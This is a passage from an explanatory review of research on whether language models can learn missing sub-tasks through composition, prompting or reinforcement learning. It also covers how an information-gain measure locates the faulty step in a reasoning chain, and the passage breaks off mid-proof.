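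The same division into three types gave a different result in programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned through reinforcement learning to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Before training, it solved almost no problems that combined separately taught features, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Afterward, it solved 60% to 70% of them. It still solved almost no transformative problems, such as finding conditions under which an object repeats its path exactly. Perhaps skills are easier to combine in programming because one can often add a feature to a program without changing the rest, whereas OMEGA's problems were deliberately chosen so that applying two skills in turn would not solve them.

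### Newer results on OMEGA

Later models have done better on OMEGA, but most of the scores don't show performance on the transformative problems separately. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives an overall score of 53.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. A model could reach that score mainly by solving harder versions of familiar problems.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports results on problems that combine or transform skills. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 on 50,000 correct solutions each, one set with widely varied strategies and the other with similar ones. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts per problem, the copy trained on varied strategies solved 45.4% of the test problems, and the other solved 39.4%. But the reinforcement learning included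 other problems from the same pools as the test, so the needed methods may no longer have been missing. The difference suggests that a model benefits from seeing several ways to solve a problem before reinforcement learning begins to favour some of them.

A method can also come from training in a different subject. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model further training on logic puzzles alone, and used a classifier to label the steps in its solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Before the puzzle training, the model almost never proposed a tentative idea to test or abandoned an approach that wasn't working. After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions, it averaged about two tentative ideas and about 0.4 abandoned approaches per mathematics solution.

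Reinforcement learning on the puzzles then reduced both kinds of step again, by 70% and 80%, and lengthened the runs of calculation and checking. When Maniparambil and colleagues added a reward for unusual correct solutions, both kinds of step largely returned. With 32 attempts per problem, the final model solved 36% of the olympiad-level problems, up from 16% before the puzzle training. On OMEGA's exploratory problems it solved 54.5%, up from 48.5% after fine-tuning alone.

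The near-zero transformative scores come from 2025 models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, so they aren't evidence of a limit on the strongest models of late 2026. The scores were also measured after reinforcement learning on problems that rewarded another method, so they don't show what the same models could do if the prompt defined the missing operation or if training rewarded discovering it.

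## Can a missing sub-task be supplied without training examples of it?

A model that has never seen a sub-task might still build it from smaller steps it already knows, follow a definition in the prompt, or find the sub-task by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

### Building it from smaller steps

Multiplication is outside the span of adding and doubling, but anyone who can add can work out 7 × 6 by adding up sevens and keeping count:

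| Sevens so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 42 |

For 7 × 6, the chain stops when the count reaches 6, after five additions. For 7 × 3 it would stop after two, and for 7 × 60 after 59. No fixed sequence of additions works for every second number, since five additions always multiply by 6.

Besides adding, the model has to compare the count with the second number after each step and decide whether to continue. If the training data contain only adding and doubling, comparing is missing too. Looping is a different kind of requirement, because Ton and colleagues define the span to contain only fixed sequences. Kong and colleagues include branching and looping as routing mechanisms in their theory, but the ten mechanisms in their experiments only determine which inputs a function receives.

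Repeated addition is also slow. Multiplying 7 by a million this way takes 999,999 additions, and any of them could go wrong. Doubling takes fewer steps. For example, two sevens are 14 and four sevens are 28, so six sevens are 14 + 28 = 42. For a million sevens, 19 doublings and six additions are enough, once the model has worked out which doublings to add together. Both methods use sub-tasks the model may already have, but doubling is harder to think of.

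Whether multiplication counts as missing therefore depends on which steps we treat as primitive and whether we allow loops. Experiments can be ambiguous in the same way. In one test in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small transformer applied two operators in a row to six-bit numbers. There were seven operators, and the training data covered 48 of the 49 possible pairs. The held-out pair was an unseen rule if a rule is a pair of operators. But each operator appeared in other training pairs, so no single operation was missing and the test was of a new combination.

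Computer scientists have long known that a machine that can run loops needs very few primitives. Given enough time and storage, it can compute anything a computer can if it can add 1 to a number, subtract 1, check for zero and choose its next instruction accordingly. Similar results hold for models that write one token at a time. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even a very simple (linear) predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. But it needs the right training dataset, which someone would have to design for that function.

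Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed something similar for an existing model. They built a system of 2,027 rules that can simulate any computer, then found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that generating text token by token is enough for universal computation even before training. It concludes that inherent limits on what trained models can compute do not explain their failures.

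That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. An untrained network answers ordinary questions with gibberish, so a model can be universal in this sense and still fail at almost everything. The model must also find the right procedure and keep to it. Kraus and colleagues' results on long chains give reason to doubt that it will keep to the procedure, because a model that has learned to loop from short examples may not loop correctly for longer.

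### Defining it in the prompt

The Gemini result also shows that a model can follow rules in its prompt that it has presumably never seen in training. But applying each rule takes only familiar skills: finding the matching rule and copying out its result. The prompt is part of the state, so defining a missing sub-task there turns it into a known sub-task (following a definition) with a new input.

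Defining the sub-task in the prompt works well when the definition uses operations the model knows. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested 50 rules, each made of one to five operations such as adding, doubling and squaring. The prompt stated the rule, and the model had to apply it either to numbers or to the letters a and b. When the prompt numbered the steps, Qwen3-8B got 99.8% of the letter problems right but only 83.9% of the number problems. When it divided the rule into steps itself, it got 99.3% of the letter problems and 98.7% of the number problems right. On letter problems with five operations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.5% when the prompt listed the steps and 50.0% when it had to work them out, while Qwen3-8B scored at least 99% both ways.

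*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) defines logical operators with invented names, such as BLIF, which is true when its first input is true and its second is false. Llama 3.1 70B showed an 11-point gap on chains of five operations, concentrated on the more complex of the newly named operators. But only 16 logical functions of two inputs exist, and all of them are in textbooks, so a test of this kind can't guarantee that the operation behind a new name is new to a pretrained model.

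Examples are less reliable than definitions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on nine tasks that each combine two simple ones. In one task, an asterisk before two words means the model should replace each word with its opposite, so "Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after the words means it should swap them. With both signs, "Eager Proud" becomes "Humble Listless". The prompt contained examples of each sign alone and of both together, in random order, followed by a new problem with both.

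More examples with both signs helped, but more examples with only one sign usually made the models worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each single sign rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and extra examples of an operation made them more likely to carry out that one alone. They seemed to imitate examples with matching signs. When Liu and colleagues used different signs for the combined task, so that the single-sign examples no longer matched it, adding more of those examples had little effect.

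Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples didn't reliably help either, because the models could still apply a skill at the wrong step. Rewriting each single-sign example as a combined one, with a special symbol in place of the missing step, did help. Yin and colleagues' training format uses a similar idea, with random letters where an earlier chain would be.

These models could already find opposites and swap words, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise and combine existing skills, not whether they could learn a missing one. Most of the 12 models also date from 2023. Still, the results show that a model can have an example of every sub-task in its prompt and fail to recognise that the problem needs two of them.

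A model can also fail when given a complete definition. *RL Grokking Recipe* includes puzzles adapted from the 2010 computer game Manufactoria, in which the model designs a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a string of colours. One kind of component removes a colour from the front of the string and routes the robot according to that colour, and another kind adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a notation for these factories and explained every component in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose string contains a given pattern, such as GGRBB. Qwen3-4B-Instruct never combined the components into a correct factory for any of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

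### What reward can strengthen

Reinforcement learning could help here because it doesn't need an example of the solution. But a model can only learn from what it tries, and Kong and colleagues give a precise version of this limit. Let E be some event in a solution, such as applying a certain function to a certain earlier result, and let p be the probability that the current model produces it on a given problem. Let a be the success rate of attempts that contain E, and b the success rate of those that don't. If p is between 0 and 1 and a is greater than b, then

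P(E | success) − p = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) / P(success) > 0.

By Bayes' rule, P(E | success) = p × a / P(success), where P(success) = p × a + (1 − p) × b. Subtracting p from P(E | success) gives the formula. E is therefore more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, so rewarding success makes E more likely.

For example, suppose the model produces E in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds 80% of the time with E and 10% of the time without it. Its overall success rate is 10.7%, and E appears in about 7.5% of the successful attempts. But if p is zero, the right side of the formula is also zero, because there are no attempts containing E to reward.

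Taken literally, this condition rules out very little. A language model gives every token some probability, so no text is impossible unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The practical question is how often the model produces E. If E occurs once in a million attempts and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, as in Kong and colleagues' experiments, it will appear in about one of every 62,500 problems.

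The condition also applies to the current model, which changes during training. Something the model practically never does at the start may become common enough to reward once it has learned something else. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that if every attempt fails, training leaves the model unchanged. But what a model learns from problems it can sometimes solve can carry over to harder ones it couldn't solve before.

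Kong and colleagues' experiments don't show whether reward alone can teach a model a new function. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on only 20 of the 24 functions still solved 36% of unseen three-step chains. But if the functions in each chain are chosen at random, about 58% of chains use none of the four missing functions, so the model could have reached 36% without learning them.

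### Has reinforcement learning found new procedures?

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly hasn't taught models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and counted a problem as solvable if any of a given number of attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it.

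A model with that many attempts can also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the chains for some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model use its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that a model can learn new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger model instead, but this requires training on examples.

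More recent evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changes a small number of choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%. Making the original model start with the word "Alright" was enough on its own to raise accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

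The original model could evidently carry out most of the steps. This doesn't prove that it already had the whole method, because a few words can redirect everything that follows. Its solutions became nearly twice as long with the tokens borrowed from the trained model. If the trained model had learned a new plan, those tokens could have been enough to give the original model that plan.

Studies that reach the opposite conclusion tend to look at problems that the original model almost never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* argues that averages over mixed benchmarks hide results on such problems. On the pattern puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions did not improve the model, as we would expect from Kong and colleagues' condition. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. Training with partial credit alone soon stalled, with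 almost no complete solutions. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were similar enough. Training on more general pattern matching worked, while training on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers didn't. In a harder family of puzzles, partial credit didn't help, and the model never found a complete solution.

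This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can find a procedure the model would almost never have produced before, but weaker evidence that it can supply a missing primitive. The prompt defined every component, and computer science textbooks describe machines that look for a pattern in a string, so the model may have been applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that uncertainty by training a model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. In one example, the model could shorten "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", so it would normally reduce "bae" by writing "bc" and then "a". The training data contained only such single steps. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems where the model had to reduce a string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was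 too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to write "a" directly after "bae", and it reused shortcuts like this on other problems. Training the model only on its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also imitated any invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures.

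The shortcuts also depended on the original training data, appearing only if it often contained several shortening steps in a row. A model trained on data with the same proportion of shortening steps, but more scattered, didn't reliably develop the shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, using 16 attempts each. Before, it had rarely solved any even with 1,024. It also applied a shortcut that training had never shown or required, correctly simplifying "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits. ("Y xor Y" is always false, so it can be dropped.)

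These shortcuts are new as single steps, but each replaces several steps the model already knew. The token limit, not a missing operation, had kept the model from solving the problems. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build new sub-tasks by combining old ones, which is the opposite of breaking multiplication down into additions. It doesn't show that a model can discover an operation that can't be built from what it learned in training.

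The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since two studies each found both patterns. Cheng and colleagues found that, on the same task, reinforcement learning gave a lasting advantage only when the model had first practised the separate skills. When the model had instead been fine-tuned directly on the combined questions, the version without reinforcement learning caught up after about 32 attempts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that while a trillion-parameter model was being trained, the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, but its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can do when the model has learned the separate skills but not how to combine them, and when the problems are hard but not impossible for it. Otherwise it mainly makes the model more reliable on problems it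 can already solve.

### New proofs and missing primitives

A model that proves an open conjecture has reached a result that was absent from its training data, but the proof alone doesn't show whether any primitive was absent too. If the primitives are the basic rules of logic, every proof, however original, is a combination of them. If the primitives are mathematical techniques, a new proof might contain a new one, or it might only combine techniques from existing papers in a new way. To find out which, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a single technique and then search training data that outsiders usually can't see.

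## How can information gain locate the step where a chain goes wrong?

Outsiders can look for the step where a model's chain goes wrong even without access to its training data. If most failed chains first go wrong at an addition, for example, developers could fine-tune the model on adding. Having people check every step is expensive, so Ton and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure that mainly needs the chains and the correct final answers. It assumes that a correct step makes the correct answer easier to predict.

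### First errors and inherited errors

One of their examples shows why it is hard to tell what went wrong from an incorrect final line alone. They gave Llama-3-8B the values x = 51,290 and y = 90,718 and asked for 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y.

| Step | The model wrote | Correct value | Correct given the lines before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3x | 153,770 | 153,870 | no |
| 2. 2y | 181,436 | 181,436 | yes |
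| 3. 3x + 2y | 335,206 | 335,306 | yes |

Two of the three lines contain a wrong number, but the model made only one mistake. In step 1, it was off by 100 when tripling x. In step 3, it correctly added the two numbers it had written, but the total was wrong because one of them was. Someone who looked only at the last line might conclude that the model can't add.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways of scoring steps that would treat step 3 differently. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct in its own right, so a perfect one would accept step 3. An optimal value function estimates whether a solver that never fails from a correct state could still reach the right answer. It drops to 0 after a mistake that will make the answer wrong, so it would reject step 3. Both put the first error at step 1. But if we used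 the value function to count how often each operation fails, we would wrongly count a multiplication mistake against addition.

Process reward models normally need people to label steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained one to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. Information gain doesn't need these labels for training, but it treats inherited errors more like the value function does. Correctly adding wrong numbers from an earlier step shouldn't make the correct answer much easier to predict.

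### From chains to gains

The method has four stages:

1. Collect chains that the model wrote for problems with known answers, including chains that ended in a wrong answer.
2. Cut each chain after every step. A chain of three steps gives four prefixes: the prompt alone, then the prompt with one, two and three steps.
3. Attach the correct final answer to each prefix, after a separator, and fine-tune a second model to predict that answer. This is the supervisor model.
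4. Take chains that the supervisor did not train on and measure its loss on the correct answer after each prefix. The drop in loss from one prefix to the next is the information gain of the step between them.

The example above gives the supervisor four training examples, and all of them end in 335,306, even the one with the longest prefix, whose last line contains the wrong total. The supervisor thus learns to predict the correct answer from what the model wrote, rather than the answer the model will give.

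Let Xₜ now stand for the prompt and the first t steps that the model actually wrote, and let p(Y | Xₜ) be the probability that the supervisor gives to the correct answer Y. For a single chain, the gain of step t is

gainₜ = log p(Y | Xₜ) − log p(Y | Xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the correct answer is a single token. A step that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 has a gain of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and if the next step lowers it to 0.4, that step's gain is log ½ ≈ −0.69. For answers of several tokens, Ton and colleagues average the log probabilities over the tokens, so long answers don't automatically produce larger gains.

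For a whole dataset, they average the same difference over all chains:

E[log p(Y | Xₜ)] − E[log p(Y | Xₜ₋₁)] = I(Y; Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁).

The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much step t adds to what one could already infer about Y from the text before it. The two sides are equal because Xₜ contains all the text of Xₜ₋₁, so knowing both is the same as knowing Xₜ. The average of log [p(Y | Xₜ) / p(Y | Xₜ₋₁)] is then the conditional mutual information by definition.

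The average information gain over all chains can't be negative if it is computed with the true probabilities. The gain on a single chain can be negative, because a misleading step can make the correct answer look less likely. The average over only failed chains can also be negative, because those chains are more likely to contain misleading steps. The supervisor's probabilities are estimates, and errors in them can push a small gain below zero.

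Under their assumptions, Ton and colleagues prove that the gain stays at zero from the first unidentifiable sub-task onwards. In a chain without backtracking, the step to check is therefore the first one where the gain falls to about zero or below. Some reasoning models abandon an approach and return to an earlier point. The abandoned attempt should have a low gain, and the gains should become positive again once the model is back on a useful path.

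Classifying individual steps as right or wrong also requires a threshold. In their first experiment, Ton and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a separate set of chains. Finding that threshold requires knowing which steps in those chains are wrong, so although the method trains without labelled steps, calibrating it this way still requires some.

### Predicting success instead of the answer

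Two other methods also use only chains and final answers. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the chain's own final answer will be correct. To train it, researchers label every prefix of a chain as correct if the chain ended in the right answer, and as incorrect otherwise. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used such a model only at the end of a solution, to score the whole solution. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) used the classifier's confidence after each step to label the steps automatically. A sharp drop in confidence suggests that the latest step was wrong.

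*Math-Shepherd* (2023) estimates the same probability by sampling. It cuts the chain after a step, has a model finish the solution several times, and uses the share of completions that reach the right answer as the estimate. With four completions per step, the labels were 86% accurate. The method needs no classifier at this stage, but it must generate several completions for every step of every chain.

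Both methods estimate how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, not whether it has already made a mistake. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, give the example of a model that almost always fails at division. An outcome reward model will give it a low chance of success on any division problem before it has written a step. If we treat the first point where that chance is 50% or less as the error, we will find an error where there is none.

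The information gain estimate generally drops when failure becomes predictable. If nothing earlier predicts the error, the drop occurs at the step with the error. If an earlier state already determines whether the model will fail, the estimate drops before that step, and if the prompt determines it, the estimate may not drop at all.

Information gain avoids this problem because it measures how much a step helps predict the correct answer. Suppose the model has just completed step 2 correctly and is certain to fail at step 3. Its chance of success is zero, but the result of step 2 still helps predict the correct answer, so step 2 has a positive gain.

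Havrilla and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which samples eight completions from each step and labels the step valid if at least one reaches the right answer. Suppose a model succeeds at a division 20% of the time. An outcome reward model would put the chance of success at 20% and flag the steps before the division, even if they were correct. The chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%, so the new method would usually label those steps valid. A classifier trained on these labels detected wrong steps more accurately than an ordinary outcome reward model. The method can't help if the model always fails at the division, unless a stronger model writes the completions.

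### Five numbers and five steps

Ton and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial data, where they controlled every error. Each problem starts with a list of five numbers and applies five operations, such as swapping neighbours, computing running totals, and sorting and multiplying. A program generated the chains to simulate five models, each with one unreliable step. In four of them, that step goes wrong at random in half of the chains.

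The third was designed to expose the rivals' weakness. Its third step goes wrong only when the third number in the list after step 2 is greater than 150. In the paper's sample problem, the list begins as 83, 48, 14, 98, 25 and after two steps has become 48, 131, 229, 25, 14. Since 229 is greater than 150, the third simulated model would now add random amounts to all five numbers. A classifier that has learned this pattern knows after step 2 that the chain will fail, although every number so far is correct. (In principle it could know from the prompt, because 229 is just the sum of 83, 48 and 98.)

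The supervisor for each simulated model was a separately trained copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For all five simulated models, the information gain in failed chains was positive up to the corrupted step and then turned negative. The two rival methods also found the right step when errors were random. But for the third simulated model, the outcome reward model's estimate dropped one step too early, and the completions failed from every starting point.

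These are the scores for classifying the third model's individual steps:

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| Outcome reward model | 77% | 98% | 54% |
| Sampled completions | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The outcome reward model flagged 54% of the correct steps, about what we would expect if it nearly always flagged step 2 and rarely flagged step 1. Sampling completions flagged every step, partly because the completions came from the same unreliable model, so it could not locate the error. Ton and colleagues used that model to keep the comparison fair, but a more capable model could have continued correctly from step 2 and failed only after step 3.

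The last row also shows how the researchers counted errors. A method that flags every step is right only when a step is wrong, so its 60% accuracy means that three of the five steps counted as wrong. Only step 3 was corrupt in these chains. The program applied steps 4 and 5 correctly, but to the wrong list, so the scores treat inherited errors as errors. A method does well if it flags every step from step 3 on. Its first flag then marks the first error, but the scores don't test whether it can tell that error from the inherited ones.

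### Tripling, doubling and adding

The second experiment used chains that Llama-3-8B wrote for problems like the one with x = 51,290. Both numbers in each problem were random and below 100,000, and the prompt included two solved examples. The supervisor was a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

| | Step 1: 3x | Step 2: 2y | Step 3: 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's accuracy | 80% | 98% | 42% |
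| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| Outcome reward model's estimate of success | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share of completions that succeed | 6.8% | 5.9% | 0.07% |

Llama mostly failed when one of the two numbers was large and the other small. The prompt therefore largely determined whether it would succeed, and the outcome reward model's estimate didn't change as steps were added. Completions rarely succeeded even from the first two steps. Only the information gain was clearly positive for steps 1 and 2 and close to zero for step 3.

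The size of a positive gain doesn't measure how reliably the model performs a step. Llama doubled y correctly far more often than it tripled x, yet doubling had the smaller gain.

In most of the failed chains, the first error was the addition in step 3, not an earlier mistake as in the example with x = 51,290. Step 1 was wrong in 20% of the chains and step 2 in 2%, so at most 22% of the chains reached step 3 with a wrong number. The total was wrong in 58%, so the addition was the first error in at least 36% of all chains, or 62% of the failed ones. The share of chains that failed because of an inherited error is slightly lower than 22%, at most about 21%, because 1.2% of the chains contained a wrong intermediate step and still ended in the right answer.

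For individual steps, the results were less clear than on the artificial data:

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 76% | 51% | 2% |
| Outcome reward model | 56% | 10% | 7% |
| Sampled completions | 53% | 99% | 86% |

Information gain had the highest accuracy and rarely flagged a correct step, but it missed about half of the wrong ones. Sampling completions caught almost all of the wrong steps but also flagged most of the correct ones. Many of the errors that information gain missed may have been small. A value like 153,770 is wrong, but it still lets the supervisor predict most digits of the answer.

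An accuracy of 76% is also less impressive than it looks. The figures in the table are consistent only if about 46% of the steps counted as wrong. Counting every wrong value in the failed chains as a wrong step gives the same share. For every 100 problems, the 58 failed chains contain 174 steps, and up to 80 of those (20 + 2 + 58) have a wrong value. If Ton and colleagues scored the steps this way, a rule that always marks only step 3 as wrong would have classified at least 87% of them correctly.

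One first has to know that step 3 is the weak point, which the averages over the whole dataset show. The experiment is better evidence that information gain can find a model's weakest operation than that it can find the mistake in a given chain.

### Word problems with a corrupted operation

Every chain in the two experiments so far had the same steps in the same order, but solutions to word problems vary. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, Ton and colleagues therefore grouped the steps by operation. They had GPT-4 write solutions and label each step as addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. To get the gain for addition, for example, they compared the supervisor's loss just before and just after the addition steps, and averaged over the solutions that contained any.

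They then had GPT-4 rewrite the solutions so that every multiplication was wrong. In one problem, Julie reads 12 pages of a 120-page book one day and twice as many the next, then wants to read half of the rest. The altered solution gives 12 × 2 as 46. It then correctly adds 12 and 46, subtracts the sum from 120 and halves the remainder, which gives 31 pages instead of 42.

The researchers also filtered the data so that every solution with a wrong answer contained both a multiplication and a subtraction, while solutions with a correct answer contained neither. Subtraction was never at fault, but the final answers alone could not show this, so an outcome reward model gave both operations a very low probability of success. Information gain was close to zero for multiplication, which correctly identified it as the corrupted operation.

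The design favours information gain as much as the third simulated model did. Subtraction would rarely coincide so completely with failure in a real dataset, and an outcome reward model that saw some successful subtractions could learn that subtraction does not cause failure. Errors such as 12 × 2 = 46 are also larger than those a capable model usually makes, so the wrong values give the supervisor less information.

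Julie's problem also shows a difficulty with grouping steps by operation. The subtraction uses the wrong result from the multiplication, so it shouldn't help the supervisor predict 42. In other solutions, a subtraction may come before the multiplication and be useful. An operation's average information gain therefore depends on where it tends to occur, and an operation that usually follows the faulty one could look faulty itself.

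### Errors that models made on their own

PRM800K provides a harder test. It contains model-written solutions to competition-style maths problems, with each step labelled by people as correct, incorrect or neutral, meaning that it neither helps nor does damage. The models made the errors themselves. In one solution, the model counts how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. It correctly works out that they must be multiples of 60 and rules out 120 as too big, but then gives 90 as a second one.

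Ton and colleagues again trained a GPT-2 supervisor and compared the average gains with the human labels:

| Human label | Average information gain |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.168 |
| Incorrect | 0.058 |
| Neutral | −0.011 |

Correct steps had almost three times the gain of incorrect ones, so the measure tracks correctness to some extent, even though it is computed without the labels. In theory, a wrong step should add nothing, but on average the incorrect steps still made the correct answer easier to predict. Neutral steps, which aren't errors, had the lowest gains. A low gain in a natural solution may therefore mean that the step was wrong, or only that it restated the problem or announced what comes next.

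This shows in the error rates, where information gain wrongly flagged 37% of the steps, compared with 18% for the outcome reward model. A single false alarm before the first real error is enough to place that error too early. Suppose three correct steps come before the error and false alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75% for information gain and 1 − 0.82³ ≈ 45% for the outcome reward model.

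The outcome reward model raised fewer false alarms on PRM800K, which fits the explanation of its failures in the other three experiments. In those, something in the data made failure predictable before the error occurred or linked failure to an operation that didn't cause it. Ton and colleagues built this pattern into two of the experiments, and in the Llama experiment it followed from how the model handles numbers of different sizes. They built no such pattern into PRM800K. We don't know how often natural failures are predictable in this way, so it's hard to say which method would do better on a new dataset.

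### Rewarding steps for their gain

Researchers have since used information gain more for training models than for diagnosing them. It gives each step its own score, unlike a reward based only on the final answer. Calculating it requires the correct answer, which is usually available during training.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, applied the measure of Ton and colleagues to agents that operate phone apps. Before each tap or text entry, the agent summarises the screen, plans a sub-task, decides on an action and writes that action as a command. They trained supervisor models to predict the correct command after each stage. They then sampled ten chains per action, paired better chains with worse ones, and trained the agent to prefer the better chain in each pair. The better chain had to lead to the correct action and have positive information gain at every stage.

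| Training | Accuracy on AITZ | Accuracy on AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on pairs | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| Pairs chosen by the final action only | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Pairs chosen by information gain as well | 67.0% | 72.6% |

On both benchmarks of phone tasks, more than half of the improvement came from simply training on pairs, and information gain added another 1.6 points on one and 2.4 on the other. Information gain also separated correct chains from wrong ones much better late in the chain. At first it was nearly the same for both, 0.077 for correct reasoning and 0.067 for wrong reasoning, but at the last stage measured it was 0.058 and −0.425. The wrong chains may have mostly gone wrong late, or an early mistake may have little effect on the supervisor until the agent acts on it.

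Increasing the supervisor from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters made the gains smaller and left the trained agent about as accurate as before. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger supervisor predicts the command so well to begin with that the intermediate stages make less difference to its prediction.

Several methods for agents that search for information reward each turn in a similar way, but without a separate supervisor. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model to measure how much each newly read piece of evidence raises the probability of the right answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on an earlier method that uses the probabilities of the model being trained. This avoids the need for an extra model, but the measure changes as training proceeds.

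*IG-Search* (2026) instead measures how much more likely the correct answer is after the documents a search returned than after random documents, so a search gets no credit for an effect that any added text would have. The paper notes that this quantity isn't an information gain in the strict sense, because it is calculated for one answer in one chain, not averaged. The same is true of Ton and colleagues' single-chain gain.

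*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) also applies the idea outside search. To train models not to simply agree with the user, it rewards reasoning steps that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer.

Rewarding individual steps doesn't always work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many such rewards failed to help on logic and algebra problems, across three model sizes and two datasets. They included scores from a language model acting as judge, checks of intermediate values, and rules based on the model's uncertainty. The rewards that seemed plausible for algebra were also quite different from those for logic. The gain in predicting the correct answer is not among the rewards the paper lists, and it at least has the same definition for every subject.

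## What does the information-gain test assume, and when does it mislead?

Ton and colleagues' theorem links zero information gain to an unidentifiable sub-task. It relies on an assumption about two reasoning chains that start the same and then diverge.

### Where two chains part

Consider two tasks that share their first k − 1 sub-tasks:

λ = λ₁ ∘ … ∘ λₖ₋₁ ∘ λₖ ∘ … ∘ λ_T

λ′ = λ₁ ∘ … ∘ λₖ₋₁ ∘ λ′ₖ ∘ … ∘ λ′_T′

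Let Xᵢ be the states on the first path and X′ⱼ the states on the second. Suppose that λ′ₖ is unidentifiable in the first path's sub-tasks, so no sequence of them can do the same job. Ton and colleagues then assume (Assumption 3.1) that

Xᵢ ⊥ X′ⱼ | Xₖ₋₁ for all i, j ≥ k.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once we know the last state that both paths share, nothing later on one path helps us predict anything later on the other. For example, one path might add two numbers and double the sum, while the other adds them and halves the sum. If we already know the sum, knowing the doubled value should not help us predict the halved one any better.

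Theorem 3.3 applies this to a model. Let λₖ be the first sub-task in a problem that is unidentifiable in the training data, let Y be the correct answer, and let Xⱼᴹ be the prompt together with the first j steps that the model wrote. Then

Y ⊥ Xⱼᴹ | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ for all j ≥ k.

In other words, step k and every later step have an information gain of zero. The proof goes roughly like this:

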